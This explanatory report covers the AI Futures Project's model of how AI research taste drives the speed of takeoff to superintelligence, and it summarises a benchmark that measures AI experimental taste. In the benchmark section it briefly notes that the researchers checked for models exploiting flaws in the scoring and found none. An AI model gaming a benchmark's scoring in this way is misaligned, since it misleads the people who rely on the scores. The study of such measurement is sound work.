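The model measures taste relative to the median human researcher at a leading project, who has a taste of 1. In the December version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has a taste of 3.7. Taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation multiplies it by the same factor, 3.7^(1/3.1) = 1.525. Most researchers are fairly close to the median, and a few are far above it.

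The model places AI on the same scale in two steps:

z = z₁ + k × log₁₀(E / E₁)

a = 1.525^z

In the first equation, z is how many standard deviations the AI's taste is above the human median (negative if below). E₁ is the effective compute of an AC, and z₁ is the AC's value of z. In this version of the equation, the taste slope k is the number of standard deviations AI gains each time effective compute rises tenfold. The second equation converts z into a taste value, a, that the model can compare with human taste.

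Suppose that k is 1.5 and that an AC has the taste of the median researcher. When effective compute is ten times higher, the AI is 1.5 standard deviations above the median and has a taste of 1.9. At a hundred times higher, its taste is 3.5, and at about 117 times it matches the 99.9th-percentile human. If the AC had started one standard deviation below the median, effective compute would have to grow by more than 500 times to match that human.

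Because z rises linearly with the logarithm of E, taste follows a power law, with a proportional to E^m, where m is the number of times taste doubles each time effective compute doubles. The modellers estimated this rate from AI's progress in other skills and took the spread of human taste from small surveys.

Within the human range, a survey gives a little support for multiplying taste by the same factor at each standard deviation. Twelve people answered it for the modellers, and their answers implied about the same factor per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. Above the human range, the formula is pure extrapolation. An AI three times as far above the median as the 99.9th-percentile researcher would have a taste of 3.7³, or about 51, but there is no data on researchers that good to check this figure against.

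The formula can't hold forever, since there must be some best possible way to choose experiments. The model therefore includes an upper limit on taste, and growth in taste slows as AI approaches it. The limit makes almost no difference near the human range, and the modellers found that it usually doesn't delay superintelligence by much.

### Mixing human and AI researchers

A project doesn't switch from human taste to AI taste all at once. In the model, AIs replace the researchers whose taste they exceed, and the better researchers stay. The project's taste is the average over everyone who now chooses experiments:

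T = average of max(h, a) over all research positions

where h is the taste of the human who originally held the position and a is the taste of the AI. The table applies this rule to the December distribution of human taste. With no AI, the average is 1.09, slightly above the median because a few researchers are so good.

| AI's position among human researchers | AI's taste (a) | Project's taste (T) | Gain over humans alone |
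|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below the median | 0.66 | 1.11 | 2% |
| At the median | 1.00 | 1.23 | 12% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 1.53 | 1.59 | 46% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 2.33 | 2.34 | 114% |
| 3.1 standard deviations above | 3.70 | 3.70 | 239% |

At first, better AI taste hardly matters, because the AI replaces only the weakest researchers, who contributed the least. Once the AI is two standard deviations above the median, it holds nearly all the positions, and further improvement raises the whole project's taste almost one for one. The last row corresponds roughly to SAR.

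This is why coding matters more early in the simulation and taste matters more later. If a project's AI does 90% of the coding tasks and has the taste of a median researcher, the illustrative parameters above give a throughput of 1.7 times the human-only level. Taste adds another 12%, so research effort is about 1.9 times the human-only level. If the AI's taste then improves to two standard deviations above the median with no change in coding, research effort rises to 3.7 times the human-only level.

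A simple average probably understates what the best human researchers contribute. At a company, a few people set directions for hundreds of others, so their judgement affects far more experiments than they run themselves. The average also leaves out any benefit from humans and AIs working together, though a human who notices what an AI misses could be valuable even with worse taste overall. The modellers considered a different way of averaging but didn't get to it before publication. They thought a more faithful version would have to track how much experiment compute each person and AI controls, which would make the model considerably more complicated.

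If top humans have this extra influence, the model is likely to overstate how much a mediocre AI researcher adds, because replacing the weakest staff would matter even less than the table suggests. This overstatement would matter less after SAR, when no human has better taste than the AI.

### Back to effective compute

Research effort raises software efficiency, S:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

The left side is the rate at which software efficiency rises, with time measured in units that make the model match the observed rate of progress. The parameter β measures how quickly research gets harder. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, R / S^β, which falls as S rises unless research effort rises too. Each doubling of S takes 2^β times as much research as the one before, so β would be about 0.58 in the first section's example, where that factor was 1.5.

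The equation has no separate term for training data. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the model implicitly assumes data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland suspected that modeling data properly would make progress slightly slower, at least if AI-generated data turns out to be hard to rely on, and he allowed for this when he adjusted the model's results by hand.

Finally,

E = C × S

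where C is training compute, as before. The new value of E determines coding ability and taste at the next step, and the loop starts again.

Training compute and experiment compute both grow during the simulation as the company buys more chips. The company devotes fixed shares of its total compute to training, experiments and AI coders, even when a different division would speed up research. The modellers considered an optimal division but found it hard to define. For example, a company that only wanted the best possible model at the end of the year would use all its compute for experiments at first, then switch it all to training.

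In the original version, a better training method also improved the company's AI immediately, whereas in reality the company has to train a new model first. Since August 2026 the simulation has included the leading model's training run, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

The value of β determines how long a gain in taste keeps progress fast. Suppose β is 0.3 and a project doubles its taste while throughput stays the same. Software efficiency immediately starts growing twice as fast. But by the time efficiency has risen tenfold, research has become 10^0.3 ≈ 2 times as hard, and growth is back to its original rate. To sustain the faster growth, the project needs taste to keep improving as effective compute rises.

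## Can better research taste alone make AI progress accelerate?

Better taste raises software efficiency, which gives the next AI better taste. But research also gets harder as software efficiency rises, so this loop can either speed up or slow down. The AI Futures Project calls it a taste-only singularity if better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come faster than the last, with no extra chips and no further gains in coding. "Research speed" here means how many times faster research goes with AI than it would with humans alone at the same stage. With the median parameters of December 2025, the loop fell slightly short of a taste-only singularity. But the modellers were very unsure of those parameters, and taste alone was enough in more than a third of their simulations.

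### Taste against diminishing returns

The calculation starts when AI has replaced all the human researchers, so the project's taste is simply the AI's taste. It holds coding labour, experiment compute and training compute fixed, and ignores the upper limit on taste. With training compute fixed, effective compute rises in proportion to software efficiency, so taste is proportional to S^m. Throughput doesn't change, so research effort is also proportional to S^m. Putting this into the model's equation for software efficiency gives

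dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β) × S^m = S^(1+m−β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate:

(dS/dt) / S ∝ S^(m−β)

If m is greater than β, the growth rate of software efficiency rises as software improves, so progress accelerates. If m equals β, the rate stays constant, and if m is smaller than β, it falls. When m is greater than β, software efficiency in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date, hence the word "singularity", though real progress would hit some limit first.

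Lifland explained the condition on AXRP in terms of "research stock", the total research effort a project has accumulated. To raise software efficiency by one order of magnitude, the project needs β more orders of magnitude of research stock. That efficiency gain improves research taste by m orders of magnitude, so the stock grows faster.

The December medians were β = 0.315 and m = 0.248. Each tenfold rise in software efficiency therefore requires 10^0.315 ≈ 2.07 times as much research as the one before. Better taste makes research only 10^0.248 ≈ 1.77 times as fast, so each rise takes about 17% longer than the last.

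The evidence for β is somewhat better than the evidence for m. The simulation begins in the 2010s, so the modellers could choose a β that reproduces actual progress since then. They had no similar record of research taste to use in choosing m.

### How each doubling compares with the last

Because research speed is proportional to taste, it doubles whenever S^m doubles, which requires software efficiency to rise by a factor of 2^(1/m). Over that stretch, the growth rate of software efficiency changes by a factor of

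(2^(1/m))^(m−β) = 2^(1−β/m)

The next doubling of research speed requires the same proportional rise in software efficiency, but at the new growth rate. The ratio of its length to the length of the previous doubling is therefore

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

With the December medians, β/m is 1.27 and b is 2^0.27, or about 1.2, so each doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the last. Taste doubles only after software efficiency has risen about 16-fold, and by then each further gain in efficiency takes 2.4 times as much research, which the doubled taste does not quite offset.

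The AI 2027 forecast had no m or β, but its r played the same role as m/β. Its simulation used an r of 1.56 at one point and 2.77 at another, which give a b of 0.78 and 0.64, so the modellers summarise b as about 0.7. With β unchanged, m would have to be about 0.65, or 2.6 times its median, for the December formula to give a b of 0.7. For a b of exactly 1, m would only have to be 27% above its median.

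The table shows how much b matters if the first doubling of research speed takes three months and b never changes.

| b | Time for 5 doublings (32 times) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000 times) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.8 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.7 | 8.3 months | 9.7 months |
| 1.0 | 15 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 22 months | 78 months |

When b is below 1, the total time can't exceed the first doubling time divided by (1 − b). With a first doubling time of 3 months and a b of 0.7, that limit is 10 months. However good taste becomes, b can't fall below 0.5 in the formula. The modellers consider this a limitation, though progress would already be extremely fast at 0.5.

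The length of the first doubling also matters. If the first doubling took one month instead of three, five doublings would take 7.4 months even with a b of 1.2. That is less time than a project with a b of 0.7 and a three-month first doubling would need.

Research speed can also keep doubling while progress slows down. With a b of 1.2, research speed is twice as high after the first doubling, but software efficiency is growing at only 83% of its original rate. The AI 2027 timelines model did not account for this. In it, AI that doubled research speed kept software improving twice as fast indefinitely. Lifland told AXRP that this was a mistake, and gave the extreme example of an AI that made research a million times faster. It would transform progress if a company had it today, but would achieve very little once algorithms were close to the best possible.

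### The December 2025 results

With Lifland's parameters, b was below 1 in 38% of simulations, and 17% were at least as aggressive as AI 2027, with b below 0.7. The model's chance of a takeoff as fast as AI 2027's median was also 38%, but only by coincidence. Some simulations with b above 1 had fast takeoffs, and some with b below 1 did not.

A median b of 1.2 is therefore a weak reason to rule out a taste-only singularity. The threshold is close to the middle of the modellers' range, and Lifland has since raised his estimate of how fast taste improves because of measurements of taste in 2026.

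In simulations where coding automation came early, b also tended to be lower. Among simulations that reached AI 2027's superhuman coder milestone in 2027, 35% had a b below AI 2027's median value, about twice the share among all simulations. This is partly because some parameters make automation more powerful both before and after that milestone. But the result also partly follows from the modellers' assumption that fast improvement in coding tends to go with fast improvement in taste.

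Kokotajlo wasn't sure that a takeoff is more likely to be fast if it starts early. If full automation came later, companies would have far more chips by then, and the first methods to work might use them very inefficiently. AI systems could then find large efficiency gains quickly.

### Fast takeoff with b above 1

The calculation of b leaves out growth in compute, but a real company's compute would grow. With the December medians, a tenfold rise in software efficiency lowers its growth rate by 14%. According to the throughput formula, the company could cancel this slowdown with 27% to 44% more experiment compute, depending on how plentiful coding labour is. More training compute would also help, because it raises effective compute and therefore taste.

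Chips take time to buy and install, so if software efficiency rises tenfold in a month, the company's supply of chips will hardly have changed. If the same rise takes a year, a project that fails to accelerate through taste alone will also have gained compute, which could easily make up for a b slightly above 1. The AI Futures Model therefore gives less probability than the AI 2027 model to both very fast and very slow takeoffs.

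The modellers delayed AC to about 2040 in two different ways. In both cases the model took about 4.2 years to get from AC to superintelligence, compared with 2.7 years under settings that brought AC earlier. They think this is mainly because compute would be growing more slowly by then.

Better coding also helps, though less and less as it approaches its ceiling. Just after AC, AI coders keep getting more efficient while taste catches up. A shallow investigation by the modellers suggested that compute growth contributes more than coding.

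With Lifland's parameters, the December model gave a 26% chance of getting from AC to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs chips, builds them and automates the wider economy. Chip factories take a long time to build, so this omission affects the three-year figure more. In an AXRP interview, he gave a median of two years for the same step and a one-in-five chance of more than about ten.

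### Slow takeoff with b below 1

At AC, human researchers still make many research decisions, so improvements in AI taste have less effect than the calculation of b assumes. In the previous section's example, AI taste rises by 53% when AI goes from one standard deviation below the human median to the median, but the project's average taste rises by only 11%, as if m were about a quarter of its full value. As AI goes from one to two standard deviations above the median, the project gets more than 90% of the full effect. The loop could therefore start slowly even if b is well below 1.

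The acceleration also has to end, because m effectively falls towards zero and b rises above 1 near the upper limit on taste. Nobody knows where that limit is.

#### Retraining

Retraining slows the loop because many software efficiency improvements only help once someone trains a new model with them. The AI Futures Project added this step in August 2026, originally to study policies that limit compute for AI development.

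Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated the size of the effect in two ways. Its theoretical estimate starts from a median case in which software efficiency has to double about five times before its growth rate doubles. In the terms used above, the number of doublings is 1/(m − β), so five doublings means that m exceeds β by 0.2.

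To double the overall pace, the company must also train each new model in half the time. It can do this by using one doubling of software efficiency to train an equally capable model with half as much compute, instead of a better model with the same compute. That makes six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining slows the most explosive scenarios the most. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, the company needs two.

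Forethought's other estimate comes from a simple spreadsheet simulation. It starts just after a company has trained an AI that can fully automate AI research, when software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table gives the time until capability becomes infinite in the simulation, which stands in for the end of the explosion.

| Doublings of software efficiency needed to double its growth rate | Without retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
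|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

A b of 0.7 with the December value of β corresponds to the middle row. In that case retraining doubles or triples the length of the explosion, a much larger effect than in the theoretical estimate. The spreadsheet assumes that full automation arrives suddenly, while companies are still doing long training runs, whereas in the theoretical estimate companies have gradually shortened their runs as progress sped up.

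The theoretical case seems closer to what has happened so far, since AI was already speeding up research considerably in 2026 and companies have had time to adjust. But both calculations leave out improvements that don't require training a model from scratch, such as better tools or more efficient ways of running a model. Retraining would cause less delay if these improvements are large, and more if companies can't shorten training runs by spreading them over more chips.

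Retraining never turns acceleration into deceleration in Forethought's analysis. It lengthens each turn of the loop, but training also gets faster as software improves.

#### Serial steps

Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and the steps of a training run have to happen in order. Suppose a team would normally need 20 rounds of week-long experiments to find an improvement. With five times better taste, it might need only four rounds, but even with 50 times better taste it would still need one, which would take a week.

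The AI Futures Model has no such minimum. It calculates research effort as throughput times taste, so doubling taste always doubles the rate of progress, even if the team already picks the right experiment nearly every time. When the model came out in December, Kokotajlo wanted to think more about serial speed, because the equations treated experiment compute as the main constraint. The lack of a minimum matters most in simulations with a very low b, where the last few doublings take days or hours.

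Brendan Halstead, who works on the model with Kokotajlo and Lifland, made a rough correction for this in August. In a random quarter of his simulations, he set a six-month minimum for the step from AC to AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures are guesses, but the reasoning is sound because real AI research has many more steps than the model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives retraining as an example of a delay that the modellers had only recently included, and says there may be others.

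Halstead also corrected for the model's lack of automated chip production, which makes its slowest takeoffs too slow. He gave each simulation a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability.

#### Research in parallel

A company that uses a very large number of AI researchers at once faces another constraint. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that standard growth models overestimate what such a workforce could do. In these models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there are already. But two teams that make the same discovery contribute hardly more to progress than one team would.

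Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. Today's engineers couldn't do it in ten minutes, no matter how many joined the project, because they would have to find, implement and test improvements, probably several times over. With an accurate simulation of the production line, they could test many ideas at once. He calls such tools "parallelization technology", a term that also covers systems that let many AI agents work together on one project. At any time, useful research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the number of researchers or the technology for dividing and combining their work.

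The course of an intelligence explosion then depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps up with the growth in research inputs, the explosion proceeds as in the standard models. If it improves more slowly than the inputs grow but faster than the technology being researched, the explosion is slower. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

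AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because a new copy can start with all the knowledge of existing copies, and they can all share code and results. Trammell expects this to bring a large but limited one-time gain. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did together.

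This objection applies more strongly to models that measure AI progress in workers than to a taste-only singularity, where the same number of experiments becomes more valuable. Trammell himself lists better research taste as a separate way for automation to speed up research, without a larger workforce. The AI Futures Model already limits how much extra coders can achieve with a fixed amount of compute, but it does not limit how many experiments a project can usefully run at once. Its forecasts may therefore be too fast when both chips and AI workers become very abundant.

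The problem still applies to taste to some extent, because an experiment's value depends partly on what other teams are doing. If every AI in a company picked the same experiment, they would waste most of their compute, even if it was the best experiment available.

Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The results would show how large a group can get before its agents start to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. To apply the results to the AI Futures Model, researchers would also need to repeat the test with agents that differ in research taste, since better researchers may duplicate less work.

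## How were the model's taste parameters estimated?

Three numbers determine AI taste in the December 2025 model. The first is the ratio between the taste of the best human researchers and that of the median researcher, which the modellers put at 3.7. The second is the taste an AI has when it becomes an AC, which they guessed. The third is the taste slope, for which Lifland's median was 2.1 standard deviations per year of progress at the present pace. Lifland told AXRP that the ratio came mostly from surveys and the slope from the history of AI in other fields.

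A "year of progress at the present pace" is the amount that effective compute grows in one year at today's speed. If progress became four times as fast, AI would gain the same 2.1 standard deviations in three months.

In the modellers' sensitivity analysis, the time from AC to superintelligence depended very strongly on the slope. Less favourable values of either of the other two numbers could also stretch that time beyond six and a half years.

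### The best researchers and the median

The small survey behind the AI 2027 forecast had already produced a ratio of 3.25 for taste alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked about whole companies, so respondents didn't have to judge how much one outstanding researcher adds to an ordinary team. But respondents did have to imagine two companies that don't exist, one with only its best employees and one with only its median employees.

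Before seeing any survey answers, Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed a ratio of 4 for all research skills together, well below the survey's 6.25. They also relied on conversations with researchers and on how much more companies pay their best people. Pay is useful evidence because companies have money at stake, but it also reflects engineering skill and what rivals offer.

The difference between the December model's 3.7 and the earlier 3.25 is small, but it matters. With the other December medians unchanged, a ratio of 3.25 would make each doubling of research speed take about 33% longer than the last, instead of 20%. A ratio above about 5.3 would be enough for a taste-only singularity, and surveys this small can't reliably distinguish 3.7 from 5.3.

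The model also needs an estimate of how taste varies between the median and the top. A lognormal distribution with a taste of 3.7 at the 99.9th percentile puts the 90th percentile at about 1.7, so taste rises by another factor of 2.2 between those two percentiles. The modellers used a survey with 12 respondents to check whether taste rises this evenly.

They compared the gain per standard deviation over two ranges, from the 90th percentile to the top and from the median to the top. If the distribution is lognormal, the ratio of the first to the second should be 1. The median ratio was 1.01 if the best researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if they are the best of 100. The results differ because the best of 1,000 people is further above the median than the best of 100.

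The modellers warned against putting much weight on 12 answers. People may also give similar answers to quite different questions. If they would say "about three times" whether comparing the best researcher with the tenth best or with the median, their answers are weak evidence about the shape of the distribution. Asking about the 90th percentile is only a partial check on this.

The estimate for the lower half of the distribution is even less certain. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland noted that pay differs much less between the median and the worst researchers at a leading company than between the median and the best. Companies try not to hire anyone below a certain standard, which would narrow the differences in taste below the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland ignored this effect for lack of time. A lognormal distribution gives a 25th-percentile researcher a taste of 0.75, but if hiring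 does have this effect, the true figure is closer to 1.

### The taste of an Automated Coder

The lower half matters because an AC may well start there, as the superhuman coder in AI 2027 typically did. Kokotajlo and Lifland still expected that coder to be at least as useful overall as a median researcher, because its excellent coding would partly make up for its weaker choice of experiments.

For the December model, the modellers again guessed how much taste would go with a given level of coding ability. Kokotajlo said they picked a length of coding task that AI can complete and guessed the corresponding level of skill at selecting experiments. He would have been somewhat more comfortable tying taste to how much AI speeds up coding, because he expected AI taste to be improving significantly by the time coding was 10 or 100 times faster.

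He therefore looked at the point in the simulation where AI had the same effect as making every coder ten times as fast. With his parameters, AI had the taste of a median researcher at an AI company by then, which seemed about right to him. This check only compares one intuition with another, but it would have revealed a parameter value that conflicted badly with his other expectations.

An error in this number mostly shifts the starting point. With Lifland's median slope, an AC at the 25th percentile needs about 1.8 years of progress at the present pace to match a 99.9th-percentile researcher. An AC at the median needs 1.5 years, and one a standard deviation above the median needs one year. The calendar time would be shorter because an AC speeds up research.

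### How fast AI taste improves

The modellers had no taste scores for earlier AI models, so they looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other tasks and, as Lifland explained to AXRP, tried to combine the results. They then assumed that research taste would improve at a similar rate.

At 2.1 standard deviations a year, AI would go from the median researcher to the 99.9th percentile in about a year and a half, and from the worst researcher in a thousand to the best in about three years.

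The time AI has taken to cross the human range has varied enormously. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of AI, collected examples independently of the AI Futures Model. The StarCraft figure comes from its *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020).

| Task | Part of the human range | Time to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images (ImageNet) | Untrained to trained human | 3 years |
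| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 50 years |

Lifland's slope is much closer to the image-classification result than to the others. This may be reasonable, because the games figures start with beginners, whereas the model's human range includes only researchers at a leading AI company, all specialists. AI also improves much faster now than it did during most of those decades, so 20 years of progress on a game may equal only a few years at the present pace.

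Both adjustments require judgement. Suppose the range from beginner to high professional in StarCraft is six standard deviations wide. AI would then have gained about 0.3 standard deviations a year over the 21 years. To match a slope of 2.1, those 21 years would have to equal just under three years of progress at the present rate. If they equalled six, the slope would be 1.

The choice of historical tasks could also make the slope look too steep. The modellers could only use tasks on which AI had already moved through the human range, which excludes any on which it is still stuck. These tasks also tend to have clear scores, which makes it easier to train AI on them than on research decisions. On the other hand, general-purpose models now improve at many tasks at once, so taste might not need the decades of specialised work that chess did.

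The value of m also depends on the conversion from years to effective compute, which has nothing to do with taste itself. A slope of 2.1 standard deviations a year is consistent with the December value of m, 0.248, if effective compute grows about 36-fold a year at the present pace, so that each tenfold increase adds about 1.35 standard deviations. If effective compute grew only tenfold a year, as Forethought estimated in 2025, each tenfold increase would add 2.1. That would raise m to 0.39, above the December median for β, and change the result from a slowdown to a taste-only singularity. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the modellers fitted β to past progress and would have to change it as well.

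If all other parameters keep their December values, matching AI 2027's b of about 0.7 would require a slope of about 5.5 standard deviations a year. AI would then go from the median to the 99.9th percentile in under seven months of progress at the present pace.

Lifland suggested on AXRP that researchers could measure taste directly by testing how well AI predicts the results of experiments or comes up with ideas. Kwa thought such experiments had become possible and that somebody really needed to do them. Measurements of taste appeared in 2026, a year in which Kokotajlo had not expected much evidence about takeoff speeds.

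### Taste far above the human range

With the 99.9th percentile at its more exact position of 3.09 standard deviations, the December model's conversion from standard deviations (z) to taste (a) is

a = 3.7^(z/3.09)

The last column of the table uses Lifland's median slope and ignores the upper limit on taste.

| Standard deviations above the median | Taste | Share of people this far above or further | Years of progress from the median, at the present pace |
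|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 in 6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1 in 44 | 1.0 |
| 3.09 | 3.7 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 45 | Fewer than 1 in a billion billion | 4.3 |

Kwa doubted the last row. He had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median could find research ideas about 50 times better. No such person has ever existed, so a standard deviation that far out doesn't describe differences between actual people.

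One of the model's milestones is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is by definition about 9.3 standard deviations above the median. Every simulated takeoff that reaches this milestone therefore relies on the extrapolation.

The modellers replied that taste in the model rises more slowly than the formula implies, because of the upper limit. They considered the formula a good approximation around the human range and cited the survey of 12 people.

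The survey covers only humans, so it can't be used to answer Kwa's question. The limit on taste may not help much either. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that taste at the limits of intelligence would be at least 1,000 times the best human's, and the formula reaches that level only at about 19 standard deviations. A limit that high would leave plenty of room for rapid growth at nine standard deviations.

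Other curves would fit the human data about as well, and no survey of human researchers could show which one is right. For example, taste could follow the formula up to the 99.9th percentile and then increase by a fixed amount, about 1.6, with each further standard deviation, instead of being multiplied by 1.5. At nine standard deviations, taste would then be 13, less than a third of the model's figure.

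Chess offers some evidence that skill keeps rising beyond the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* counted at least 14 years of further progress after programs overtook the best players, and found no known upper bound. The highest rating was still rising, from 3529 in 2019 to 3558 in July 2020. This makes it less likely that research taste stops improving just above the best human. But the chess results don't show how much the extra taste would be worth, because a chess program only has to beat its opponent, while a researcher with superhuman taste benefits only if much better experiments exist.

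### The people who set a project's direction

Kwa also suspected that a simple average understates the influence of the people who set research directions. He thought the top 0.3% of researchers (three people in a project of 1,000) probably contribute more than about 1.1% (0.3% × 3.7).

Suppose, for illustration, that these three effectively choose half of the project's experiments. Without AI, the project's taste is then about 2.4, instead of 1.09 under the model's simple average. Replacing the weaker staff with AIs that have a median researcher's taste raises it by 3% instead of 12%. With AI two standard deviations above the median, the gain is 26% instead of 114%. With AI that matches the best humans, it is 54% instead of 239%, because the best humans were already making many of the decisions.

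The earlier AI 2027 forecast was closer to Kwa's view. In it, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that today's mixed workforce is halfway between an all-median workforce and an all-best one. With a taste ratio of 3.7, that assumption would make the mixed workforce about 1.9 times as good as an all-median one. The simple average in the December model makes it only 9% better.

The modellers replied that switching to another kind of average would be a small change. To help choose one, they could survey employees on how much research would slow down if their company lost its three best researchers. The answers would show how much influence those researchers have now, which a comparison between two imaginary companies can't show.

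## How does AI research taste compare with that of human experts?

By October 2026, the best AI model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, did better than human experts on TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark of experimental taste. It made as much progress as the experts with less than half the experiment compute, a compute multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best model of December 2025 had scored below 0.3. But the benchmark's tasks were smaller and tidier than most research at a leading AI company.

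### Separating taste from coding

A good score on an ordinary AI research benchmark can come from good ideas, or just from code with fewer bugs. To separate the two, Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between a Researcher and a Coder. The Researcher is the person or model being tested, who decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, but may not write or run any experiment code. The Coder, an AI agent that is always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code without knowing whether a human or a model is directing it.

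The Researcher describes each experiment in words. A monitor, also an AI model, sends the description back if it specifies details of the code or leaves research decisions to the Coder. The Coder then does exactly what the description requires and reports the results without interpreting them or suggesting what to try next. Meanwhile, the Researcher can watch the training curves, ask another AI model how the work is going, or cancel the experiment.

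The web-text task from the first section illustrates the decisions involved. The Researcher can choose, order and repeat documents, delete words or lines from them, and use existing models to rank them by quality. The rules forbid translating documents or generating new ones, and the training program is fixed apart from settings such as the learning rate.

The final test uses filtered, high-quality web text, which is much cleaner than the pool the Researcher selects from. After every experiment that produces a model, the Researcher sees the model's error on one sample of this text. A second sample, whose results stay hidden, determines the final score. This discourages the Researcher from adjusting the selection to suit only the visible sample.

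TasteVal has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep private so they don't end up in training data. Each run gets 40 hours on one H100 chip and 120 hours of elapsed time, and the Researcher has to keep working until one of the two runs out. The benchmark covers 20 models from 2023 to 2026, with six runs per task in the main comparisons.

Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two on each task, and the best attempt on each task became the human baseline. This baseline is higher than a typical expert's performance. If the experts were a random sample of researchers, the best of three would on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above the median. So a compute multiplier of 1 isn't the same as a taste of 1 in the AI Futures Model, which is the taste of the median researcher at a leading project. But three people are too few to show what the best researchers in the field could do.

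### Measuring taste in hours of compute

The compute multiplier compares how much chip time the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

M = expert's hours / model's hours

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier M is 40/20 = 2. If the expert takes 20 hours to match the model's final score after 40, M is 20/40 = 0.5. OpenAI's o1 has an M of 0.07, so the experts needed about 7% of its compute budget, or just under three hours, to match its final score.

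These hours are serial, so a multiplier of 2 helps as much as doubling a chip's speed, and more than adding a second chip. As a rough estimate, using the AI Futures Model's exponent of 0.65 for experiment compute, a company would need about 3.6 times as many chips, and enough coders to keep them all busy, to match Opus 5.5's serial gain of 2.3.

Comparing every model directly with the experts would work badly at the extremes. A very weak model may never reach an expert's first score, so it would be rated the same as a slightly better model that also falls short. A very strong model may pass the expert's best score early, and its later progress would not affect the multiplier.

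Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use three reference points: GPT-4, the human experts and Opus 5.0. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in time. They then convert the result to the expert scale using other models that they can compare reliably with two neighbouring references. Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 is based partly on a comparison with Opus 5.0. The conversion adds some uncertainty, because the ratio between two references varies up to ninefold across tasks, but comparing every model directly with the experts hardly changes the recent rate of growth.

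A second measure, the performance multiplier, is the Researcher's final score after the full 40 hours, on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the best expert attempt gets 1. It does not measure how quickly the Researcher made progress.

### The results

The table includes about half of the models. Square brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
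|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 [1.15, 4.37] | 1.14 [1.01, 1.31] |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 [0.75, 3.70] | 1.09 [0.91, 1.29] |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 [0.77, 3.02] | 1.13 [0.94, 1.32] |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 [0.69, 2.33] | 1.11 [0.91, 1.35] |
| Human experts (best per task) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 [0.45, 1.78] | 1.01 [0.80, 1.37] |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 [0.31, 1.09] | 0.92 [0.71, 1.15] |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 [0.16, 0.54] | 0.70 [0.39, 0.98] |
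| GPT-5 | 0.12 [0.06, 0.21] | 0.53 [0.22, 0.73] |
| o1 | 0.07 [0.03, 0.14] | 0.22 [0.06, 0.48] |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 [0.01, 0.08] | 0.22 [0.06, 0.55] |

Opus 5.5 is the only one of the 20 models whose interval lies entirely above 1 in the standard set-up. Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.0 are probably ahead of the experts but could plausibly be behind. Jaffe and Sherburn found no runs in which any of these four models exploited flaws in the scoring, so cheating doesn't explain their scores.

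The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can be orders of magnitude higher on one task than on another. But these errors largely affect all models in the same direction, so the estimate of growth over time is more reliable than any single model's score. If the eight tasks happen to suit AI, for example, most models will score too high, but the ratio between an old model's score and a new one's will be distorted less than the scores themselves.

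The compute multiplier rose about 85-fold from GPT-4, released in June 2023, to Opus 5.5. Until December 2025 it doubled every 14.0 months (interval 6.6 to 54), which is about 1.8-fold growth per year. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0), which is 16-fold growth per year.

Jaffe and Sherburn looked for the break by splitting the data at each model's release and finding the date where two separate trends most improved the fit over a single trend. The best date was 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The exact date is uncertain, since it was the best one in only 48% of resampled data sets, but in most of the others the break was at a nearby release. When they left out the two newest models, 82% of the resampled data sets still showed a clear break. In all the variations they tried, the median doubling time after the break was between 2.5 and 3.0 months.

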